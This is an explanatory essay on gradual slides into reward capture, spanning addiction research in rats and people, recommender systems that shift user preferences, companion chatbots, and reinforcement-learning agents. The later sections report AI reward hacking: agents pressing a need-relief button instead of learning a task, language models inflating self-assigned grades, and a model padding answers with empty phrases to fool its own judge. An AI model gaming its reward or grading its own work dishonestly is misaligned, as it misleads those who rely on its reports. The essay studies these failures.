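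### Wanting, liking and habit

A user could also come to want a drug more without feeling worse between doses. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish wanting a reward from liking it. Redish (2021) describes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* how they filmed the faces of rats, which show something like pleasure or disgust at different tastes. Altering dopamine signals changed the rats' drive to get a reward but not their expressions, while altering the brain's opioid signals did change their expressions.

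*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes wanting in this sense as a magnet-like pull. It comes in pulses when an animal meets a cue for the reward, and its strength depends on what the animal has learned and on the current state of its brain. According to the theory of incentive sensitisation, repeated drug use makes the brain react more strongly to such cues. A smoker might then find the sight of a packet harder to resist each year without enjoying cigarettes any more than before, so he would miss the change if he only asked himself how much he enjoyed smoking.

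Sensitisation to one drug can carry over to another. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes rats that worked harder for cocaine after earlier treatment with morphine, even though their last dose was at least five days before. Dopamine release falls in rats whose drug intake escalates, which fits allostasis better than sensitisation, at least during the weeks when intake is rising. Sensitisation may matter more for relapse, when a cue brings back the urge after a long break.

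Drug use can also turn into a habit. Psychologists test for habits by making a reward worthless, for instance by letting a rat eat its fill, then checking whether it still presses the lever for food. A rat pressing to get the food will stop, but one pressing out of habit will carry on for a while. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports that repeated cocaine pushed rats towards habit and made them respond to a reward cue that had no effect on undrugged rats.

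*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* models this shift as a hierarchy, with abstract decisions such as whether to seek the drug at the top and detailed routines at the bottom. Early on, the top level is in control, and punishment quickly discourages drug seeking. If no punishment comes, the lower levels gradually develop a strong preference for the drug, and later punishment does little to change it. The timing matches that in animals, which stop responding to harmful consequences only after prolonged use.

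### A value that keeps growing

In 2004 Redish had proposed a model of addiction in which no deficit or sensitisation is needed. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* starts from temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate V of how much reward it can expect from each situation. When it moves from situation S_k to S_l and receives reward R, it computes an error:

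$$\delta = \gamma^{d}\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k)$$

Here d is the delay and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that take longer to arrive. The agent then adds ηδ to V(S_k), where η is a learning rate. If things went better than expected, δ is positive and the estimate goes up. Once the estimate is right, δ is zero and learning stops. Bursts of dopamine seem to carry a signal much like δ, since they follow a surprising reward and fade as the reward becomes predictable.

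Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the reward was a surprise. Redish represents this with an extra term D:

$$\delta = \max\{\gamma^{d}[R(S_l)+V(S_l)] - V(S_k) + D(S_l),\; D(S_l)\}$$

The second entry in the braces keeps δ from falling below D, so every dose raises the estimate a little more, however high it already is.

Redish's simulations used R = 1 and D = 0.025. If we ignore delays, treat the dose as the end of the sequence, and assume a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate starts at 0 and passes 1, the true reward, after 36 doses. An ordinary reward would never push it past 1. Each later dose of the drug adds 0.0025, so after 400 more doses the agent values the drug at 2 while still receiving a reward of 1.

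This is close to a pure slide. Each step is tiny and looks just like the one before, and the agent never decides to prefer the drug. It keeps choosing between options by their estimated value, but its estimate for the drug keeps rising. A large enough alternative reward can still outweigh the drug, but it has to be larger the longer the agent has been using. Redish contrasts this with rational addiction because his agent eventually turns down larger rewards for a smaller one.

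He thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit, as they do in the model, and showed that they stay finite if dopamine loses 1% of its effect with each dose. One of the model's predictions had some early support. In rats trained to associate a signal with cocaine, both the signal and the drug triggered dopamine release, whereas a fully predicted natural reward triggers little.

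Other predictions of Redish's model did worse. If a tone already predicts food, a rat learns little about a light added later, because the food is no surprise. This is called blocking. The model predicts no blocking with cocaine, because δ is always positive and the rat should keep learning about the light. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking did occur.

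The model also predicts that a shock straight after the drug would not deter the agent, even on its first day of use, because δ can't fall below D. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy* points out that this contradicts the animal evidence. *Disordered gambling* adds that human tests of Redish's hypothesis are inconclusive, and that the model seems to allow only drugs to create an addicted state, which leaves gambling unexplained. By 2021 Redish was treating addiction as a set of possible failures in several decision systems, including this kind of runaway learning.

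### When there is something else to do

These theories try to explain why an animal takes more of a drug. Whether it has lost the ability to do anything else is a separate question. *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) illustrates the idea of addiction as compulsion with a drinker, quoted by William James, who said he would pass in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. The long-access rats faced no such danger, and cocaine was the only reward in their cages, so taking more of it during the six-hour sessions may have been a sensible choice.

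In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats one lever for cocaine and another for twenty seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice, then made eight choices between them. The sweet water was preferred by 94% of the rats. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold didn't change that, nor did making the rats wait up to 18 seconds for the water. Quadrupling the presses required for both rewards strengthened the preference for the water.

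The most telling group was eleven rats that had already had access to cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks. Their intake had risen from about 7 to 26 milligrams a day, as in the 1998 experiment. After ten days of choices, none of them preferred cocaine, so they had escalated their intake without meeting the definition of reward capture.

Company can also draw rats away from drugs, so the effect doesn't seem limited to sweet tastes more concentrated than those rats evolved with. In experiments by Marco Venniro and colleagues, a rat could press one lever for a drug or another to open a door and meet a fellow rat. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that they chose the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days on methamphetamine. Craving normally grows during abstinence, and rats that lost access to the drug pressed the lever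 for it more after 15 and 45 days than on the first day. Rats that had given it up for company showed no reliable increase. The original paper, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), found that the protection weakened when the door opened late or when opening it brought a punishment.

Not all results agree. Ahmed estimates that about 15% of rats do prefer cocaine to the alternative. *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013) found that longer access to heroin led rats to choose it over sweet water more often. An alternative reward can also complement the drug rather than replace it. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes a rat that could earn cocaine or a break from the task of avoiding shocks. The rat kept taking the two in nearly the same proportions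 even when the relative work required for each changed fourfold.

The human evidence also suggests that most drug users are not captured. Ahmed concludes that only a minority become addicted, even with cocaine. The surveys behind that claim are old, and the best known dates from the early 1990s in the United States. It found that about one in six people who had ever tried cocaine had become dependent on it at some point, as had nearly one in four who had tried heroin. These figures cover only dependence, so they would miss people whose use rose for a while and then fell without their becoming dependent.

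Many people who become addicted later stop. The sociologist Lee Robins studied US soldiers who had returned from Vietnam, where about a fifth of them said they had been addicted to narcotics. Only about 12% of those men became addicted again, even briefly, within three years of their return. They had left behind the war, their companions and a cheap supply all at once, so the study can't show which of these mattered most. But the low relapse rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use fixes a person's future behaviour.

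The psychologist Gene Heyman draws on similar findings in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) to argue that most people who have been addicted eventually quit, usually without treatment and often because of work, money or family. People who attend clinics are a misleading sample, because many of them have found quitting unusually hard. Drug use also responds to incentives. Redish cites evidence that people choose cocaine less often when the alternative is a larger sum of money, which may be why some treatment programmes succeed by paying patients in vouchers.

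Heyman's argument counts against the idea that addiction has a point of no return. If many addicts can stop when their circumstances change, a slide into addiction is often reversible even at a late stage. This doesn't show that quitting is easy or that addicts are content with their choices. Heyman relies on melioration, so he can hold that each day's drug use is voluntary even though the cumulative result is disastrous.

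### What moves first, and who could see it

*Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* also reports that reward thresholds in the long-access rats changed before their drug intake did. The first measurable change was therefore in how rewarding the rats found something other than the drug. An experimenter could detect this with an electrode in the rat's brain, but a person has no such instrument and might blame a flat or irritable week on bad sleep or a difficult job.

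Drug intake is much easier to observe, but the choice of baseline matters here too. In the 1998 experiment, intake had clearly risen within a week compared with the first session. Compared with the fifth session, however, there was no reliable increase in the sixth, seventh, fourteenth, fifteenth or sixteenth. Someone who compared each day's intake only with that of the previous few days could have watched for most of the experiment and seen only noise.

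Willingness to put up with harm comes later still. In a study described by Oxford University Press, rats took cocaine for about three months while researchers repeatedly tested whether they would keep trying to get the drug when it was unavailable, accept shocks to get it, and work harder for it. All three behaviors increased in the rats most prone to relapse, but only after many sessions. Rats that are impulsive or prefer new surroundings before their first dose are more likely to become compulsive users, but these traits don't show when an animal has started to become one.

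To tell whether a drug has captured an animal, researchers have to offer it an alternative. A rat that will give up cocaine for sweet water and one that won't may take the same amount of cocaine when nothing else is available. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* measures this preference by increasing the work required for sweet water, up to 16 times that for cocaine, until the rat chooses both equally often. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* (2025) fits a similar test into 21 choices, with the work required for sugar rising after each one, and finds that the results change with dose, hunger and punishment. Repeating such a test over weeks of drug use could show an animal's other rewards losing value relative to the drug, even while the animal would still choose them if they required little enough work.

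## Do recommenders and companion chatbots move people by small steps?

Unlike a lever that gives a rat the same drug every time, a recommender system changes what it delivers according to what the user did last. The system, which picks the next video or post on a platform such as YouTube, shows some items, records which ones the user clicks, and then shows more like them.

An invented example shows how far this loop can shift a feed. A woman clicks on 20% of the cooking videos she sees and 22% of the diet videos. Her feed starts half and half, and each day the system sets the ratio of the two to match the previous day's clicks. The share of diet videos rises from 50% to 52% after one day, 72% after ten and 95% after thirty, but never by more than two and a half percentage points in a day. Over the thirty days, the share of videos she clicks on, which is the system's reward signal, rises from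 21% to just under 22%.

The woman's feed has changed, but her tastes haven't. If watching diet videos also made her keener on dieting, the system would be changing the person whose clicks it learns from. Theorists have mostly worried about this change in people's tastes, while much of the field evidence concerns changes in their feeds.

### An incentive nobody wrote down

A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning program would find the second way. A program that counts only its present reward seems safe, because changing users increases its reward only later.

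Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. A program that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way learned not to. The researchers then tried population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well a round later, so the method copied them, even though no learner had planned for later rounds and nobody had changed the scoring.

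The same method, population-based training, also increased drift in users' interests in a toy news recommender. In this simulation, putting an article at the top of the feed always raised users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Krueger and colleagues built that drift in, so its existence proves nothing. They found that population-based training made users' interests change faster and further, but only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier moves, worked in the game but not in the recommender.

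This result is relevant to the third test for a slide, which is that no step was a decision to be captured. Selection among learners can produce a recommender that benefits from changing its users, even if no learner ever compares changing them with serving them.

### Which self keeps the score

Once a system can change people's preferences, its score depends on which preferences we use to judge it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured this effect in a simulation. They trained one recommender to maximise engagement in the current round and another to maximise it over a series of rounds. They then scored both by the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they had started with, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

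| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted recommender | Long-sighted recommender | Long-sighted, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender easily beat the short-sighted one when judged by users' current preferences, but it had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The last column shows the results when Carroll and colleagues penalised it for shifting preferences by giving all three scores equal weight in training. Engagement fell by about 30%, but the other two scores rose well above those of either unpenalised recommender.

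We can't apply these numbers to real platforms, because Carroll and colleagues programmed the users to drift towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and chose a setting in which a long-sighted recommender would exploit this. The method may transfer better, because a model given only past recommendations and clicks ranked the long-sighted recommenders in the same order as a ranking based on the users' true preferences. However, the model needed an assumption about how preferences turn into clicks.

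The table doesn't settle which row should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned that into a formal problem. They write θ for everything about a person that affects how she judges an outcome, and let it change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. The same action a in situation s can then earn a different reward R under each θ. Two natural goals for the system are

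$$U_{\text{current}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The first adds up the person's judgement of each step at the time, and the second uses her judgement at the start for every step. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over a long period come closest to the first.

In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, exposing him three or more times scores higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where only one change of preferences is possible and it is irreversible. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average in the long run, a system that maximises current satisfaction will make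 the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Shorter planning doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets attention at once but loses trust only later, so a system that doesn't plan ahead has no incentive to avoid it.

Judging by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, much as a fixed baseline would have protected the pill-taking Gandhi. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, the same rule would keep him a believer and pull him back if he began to doubt. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. The rule would require his AI assistant to push him into poetry and keep him there, because that was his initial preference.

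Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find that each either encourages influence that people might object to or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious, one of their own proposals, requires every version of the person to consider the system at least as good as no system, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that requirement.

### How far feeds move people in practice

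These models show what could happen to people under certain assumptions. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) later tested its own model of the feedback loop, first in simulations and then with hundreds of participants, whose activity changed the rankings during the experiment. The increase in extremism and polarization it reports fits the earlier theory, but an experimental ranking is still quite different from a commercial platform.

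Someone who watches extreme videos on YouTube may be following its recommendations or her own taste. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts, or bots, to separate the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom watched mostly far-right news, from a panel of 87,988 Americans. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that history, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. Of the other three, one followed the top sidebar recommendation, one a random sidebar recommendation and one a random homepage recommendation.

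The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. It didn't shrink or grow over the 60 videos, so there was no sign of recommendations leading viewers step by step to more partisan videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, and a longer far-right history made no difference. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right suggestions after 90 videos.

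Self-selection, then, seems to explain most of what people watch when it comes to partisan news on YouTube. The evidence covers only desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm, and the bots squeezed months of viewing into a few days. More fundamentally, bots have no tastes to change, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether YouTube's suggestions lean towards the extremes, but not whether watching them changes anyone. Earlier recommendations could also have partly shaped the tastes viewers had at the start of the experiment.

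Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether recommendations change people's attitudes. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube whose recommendations the researchers controlled. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes in the short term. But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is good evidence against a sudden effect but very little evidence against a slow one.

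The best evidence of lasting movement comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 people finished (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. For instance, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance didn't change. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no significant effect on their opinions.

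Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. Following an account takes one tap and is easy to defend, but each follow changes the feed until the user unfollows the account. This may also be why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

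This is the closest any of these field studies comes to finding that people's opinions drifted, and the change is small. Surveys at the beginning and end can't show whether opinions moved gradually. Users had also chosen their own feeds before the experiment, so people who prefer a chronological feed may be easier for an algorithm to influence.

### An extra 48 minutes a day

Time on a phone is easier to measure than opinion. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used an app to record the screen time of about 2,000 American adults. They define addiction as habit, where use today increases later use, combined with poor self-control, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

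To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, over the three paid weeks. It was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes below it in the three weeks after that. To test self-control, the researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits, which users mostly couldn't override on the spot. The tool was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. Average use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day.

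Self-control problems and habit strengthen each other, because a lapse today feeds the habit, which adds more minutes later. Allcott and colleagues modeled both and estimated that people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, a drop of 31%, if they had no self-control problems. The experiment measured only the 22 minutes, and the rest depends on the model's assumptions about how habits form and fade. The effect also varies widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same trial, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, before short videos took over most platforms, so today's figure could be quite different.

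The participants predicted fairly accurately how long the effect of the payments would last. Someone who acted on such a forecast would start cutting down as soon as she heard that payments were coming, because a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. People who heard three weeks ahead made only about 12% of the cut that the model predicts for such a person. This looks like melioration, except that these people knew how today's choice affects tomorrow's.

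The trial doesn't show escalation, however. The control group's use stayed fairly steady over the three months, unlike the cocaine intake of the long-access rats. Some participants may have formed their habits gradually, years before the trial.

Feeling addicted to an app may also differ from addiction to a drug. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (2026), Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues looked for three signs of addiction in TikTok users. In the first experiment, 95 people chose how much effort to put into earning time on TikTok or Netflix. They were no more willing to work for TikTok than for Netflix. The gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok, but only because people liked it less, whereas under incentive sensitisation theory the wanting should grow.

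The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they didn't. Gunschera and colleagues made the app less enjoyable by removing its colour and sound. Someone acting out of habit should keep working for it anyway, but the people who felt addicted were no more likely to do so than the others.

Some of these results are weak. In the comparison with Netflix, the data were only about three times as likely if wanting was equal as if it differed. Across the whole second sample, readiness to work for TikTok didn't drop when the colour and sound were removed, although enjoyment dropped sharply. Either TikTok is a habit for nearly everyone who uses it, or the measure is too insensitive to detect changes in wanting. The experiments also measured existing users at a single point in time, so they can't show how anyone's wanting developed.

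### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to see wanting and liking diverge. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using a chatbot whose friendliness they could adjust by degrees. They found a direction of activity inside Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with public weights, that produces relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming feelings of its own and showing interest in the user's life. They made two warm versions by adding this direction and two cold versions by subtracting it, and left a fifth unaltered.

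A sample of 2,028 British adults each signed up to talk to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional topics and half politics. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the chatbot.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to four points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than at first and the cold ones more so. Attachment, however, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and these ratings rose by about two points a week on average, slightly faster with warmer versions. People who had used a warm version also rated their intention to seek AI companionship in future about six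 points higher, though a single session had no such effect. Warmth made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health.

On average, then, wanting and liking diverged. Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by their trends and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. Some of that 23% could be due to chance, because sorting people by the direction of two noisy trends will put some in every group. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

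People's liking and attachment both peaked at half the strength of the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 is slightly less warm than that. Developers who train models on ratings of single conversations collect those ratings at the point where warmth appeals most.

Whether attachment grew by small steps is less clear. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the expected loss may partly explain it. Participants also couldn't escalate their use, much like the short-access rats, because Kirk and colleagues fixed the number and length of the conversations. A trial that let people talk for as long as they liked would show whether growing attachment leads to growing use.

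## What happens when an agent can relieve its own needs or grade its own work?

Unlike the people in the chatbot trial, a simulated agent can have unlimited access to its own reward, and researchers can record every choice it makes from the start of training. Some researchers have built agents that satisfy their needs by pressing a button, and others have let language models grade their own work. Both designs seem well suited to producing a gradual slide into reward capture, because each press or generous grade does so little harm.

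### A button that resets every need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640, so a quick solution earns almost 1.

The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open or close doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly with every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or moving a door brings the matching need down to zero. Metoyer adds up the squares of the three needs to get the agent's drive, D, and rewards the agent for reducing it:

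$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$$

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the needs. Picking up the key at the start gives a reward of about 0.25, because it lowers one need from 0.5 to 0. The key and the door are both on the way to the goal, so this reward helps guide the agent there.

In half of the main runs, Metoyer added a button that sets all three needs to zero from anywhere in the grid. Pressing it is a nearly perfect comfort choice because it earns a reward of 0.75 at the start of an episode and uses only one step, which lowers the reward for reaching the goal by about 0.0014. The best plan for the whole task includes one or two presses, so a reviewer who saw a single press would have no reason to object.

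However often the agent presses, its total relief in an episode can't exceed 0.75. The rewards over T steps add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

because every drive except the first and last cancels out. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the final drive can't be negative, so the sum is at most 0.75. A press only sets one of the values in the middle to zero, which doesn't stop them cancelling. In effect, the agent loses as much reward while its needs grow back as it gains from relieving them again. The same cap holds if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

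An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that each had a solution worth at least 1.46 when the button was available. An agent that maximised its reward would press the button once or twice and solve the task.

### Agents that never learned

Metoyer trained 80 agents with the button and 80 without it, for two million steps each, and counted the task as solved if an agent reached the goal in at least 90% of attempts by the end of training. The task was solved by 71 of the agents without the button and two of the agents with it. In a second task, fetching a ball from behind a locked door, all 20 agents succeeded without the button and none succeeded with it.

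Most of the agents with the button never learned the task, so the training records don't fit the idea of a slide, even though these totals do. By the end of training, these agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. All but one had reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but mostly by chance.

Besides the two agents that solved the task, 77 reached the goal at some point and later failed. Only seven of these had shown partial skill that then declined, which Metoyer defines as reaching the goal in at least 10% of recent attempts and then losing at least half of that success rate. Those seven had little skill to lose, since they peaked at between 10% and 20%, and some agents whose choices stayed close to random peaked at 9%.

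Metoyer also asked whether button use rose before success fell. Metoyer could time both events in only seven agents, six of them from the group that declined, and button use rose first in all seven. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, in the two settings those agents came from, 39 of 40 agents pressed well above the chance rate at some point in the first 3% of training, including the two that went on to solve the task. Almost any later decline would have come after this early rise.

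Metoyer also warns against saying that the agents "learn to tamper". The agent has seven actions, so one that acts at random presses the button on about 14% of its steps, or about 91 times in a full episode. The trained agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps where needs grew slowly, and on 19% to 27% where needs grew four times as fast. Metoyer's safer summary is that the agents fail to learn the task, keep acting almost at random, and adjust their pressing to how fast their needs grow.

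The reward formula suggests one reason the button gets in the way of learning. Frequent pressing keeps the needs low, so picking up the key or opening the door relieves almost nothing and the hints disappear. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their average drive was between 0.02 and 0.04, so even relieving every need at once would usually have produced very little reward.

Lost hints can't be the whole explanation. In one setting, Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone, with no reward for relief, and 11 of 20 solved the task, compared with one of 20 when agents had the relief reward and the button. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards from pressing drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but didn't test this. The result may also depend on the learning algorithm, which gave agents a small bonus for acting randomly, and Metoyer didn't vary that bonus.

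Some agents without the button relieved a need another way, by dropping the key and picking it up again. Nine of the 80 failed like this, all in one of the settings where needs grew quickly. In the second task, agents without the button also exploited the reward early in training by picking up the key repeatedly, typically peaking at 8 to 28 times an episode. By the end of training, they picked it up once or twice, and all of them solved the task.

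### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a cost for each press, using 20 agents at each price. The right-hand columns give the median over the last tenth of training:

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing | Steps per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

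Metoyer had predicted that only three agents would solve the task with a penalty of 0.1, but all 20 did. They learned more slowly than agents without a button, and seven still pressed the button at least once an episode, so the penalty didn't have to stop all pressing for the agents to solve the task.

A penalty of 0.1 per button press might work where 0.01 doesn't because the agents' pressing habit would then lose more than relief can bring. At 0.01, the agents pressed about 27 times an episode, for a total penalty of 0.27, well below the 0.75 that relief can bring. At 0.1, the same number of presses would bring a penalty of 2.7. In a simplified version of the grid, the best plan stops using the button once the penalty exceeds about 0.011 per press. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so learning could recover anywhere in that range, and results from one button in one small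 grid are little evidence of whether penalties work in general.

### Models that set their own grades

The reward from the button was capped, but a language model whose reward is its own grade can give itself full marks every time. Africa and Ting's dominance lemma therefore applies to it. They prove that manipulating the measurement beats honest work when manipulation is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1.

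Suppose each reward counts γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1. An agent that always manipulates collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), and no agent can collect more. An agent that works honestly for the first step and then maximizes its reward collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive, so even one honest step lowers the total. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.2, for example, the totals are 10 and 9.2.

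This lemma doesn't apply to the agents with the button, because pressing it can't give them the maximum reward repeatedly. Their best plan was to solve the task, but they failed to learn to do so, whereas a self-grading model does best by ignoring the task.

To test whether training leads models to that plan, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one version, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but an outside check determined its reward. In the control version, the outside check determined the reward and the model did not grade itself.

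When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward quickly climbed to about 0.95. Its outside score, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control group. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. Grade inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries, compared with 0.20 on film reviews.

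Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is worst on vague tasks because honest work on them has a low expected reward, r in the lemma. It is unclear what will count as a good summary, for example, while the reward for a perfect grade is certain. A low r gives manipulation a larger advantage, so it may become dominant earlier in training.

That is plausible, but the way they measure inflation could produce the same pattern. A model that always gives itself a 1 has an inflation of 1 minus its outside score. Its inflation would be 0.20 if it classified 80% of reviews correctly, and 0.95 if it scored 0.05 on summaries. The two reported figures could therefore come from the same habit of giving full marks. Comparing the grades themselves, on tasks where the models do equally well, would test the explanation better.

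Separating the grade from the reward reduced grade inflation on reviews and arithmetic to around zero or below. On summaries, the models still graded themselves about 0.55 too high, even though they gained nothing by it. Africa and Ting attribute this to ordinary overconfidence. Someone who relied on those grades to check the summaries would still have been badly misled.

An agent that grades its own work doesn't always abandon the task. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Llama mostly gave up on its tasks, but it didn't first produce good summaries for a long period, so its case, like the button, is a poor example of gradual decline.

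### Learning the task, then losing it

An agent slides into reward capture only if it does the task for a while and then stops. This happened when Rentschler and Roberts trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems (*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, 2026). After each solution, the researchers asked the same model whether the answer was correct, and gave a higher reward the more probability it assigned to the word "Yes".

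At first, the model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as when the researchers trained it on the true answers. But as training continued, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had started repeating its final answer and adding empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". These additions made a "Yes" more likely even when the solution was wrong.

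Adding three other models as judges didn't prevent the collapse, because most of them accepted the same kind of empty reasoning. Giving the judge the true answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented it, and at 10%, accuracy stayed stable.

A model can also grade itself by taking a vote among its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model solve each maths problem 32 times and rewarded the solutions that agreed with its most common answer. This helps at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. On one set of competition problems, the model initially improved about as fast as it did when graded against the true answers. Its performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed.

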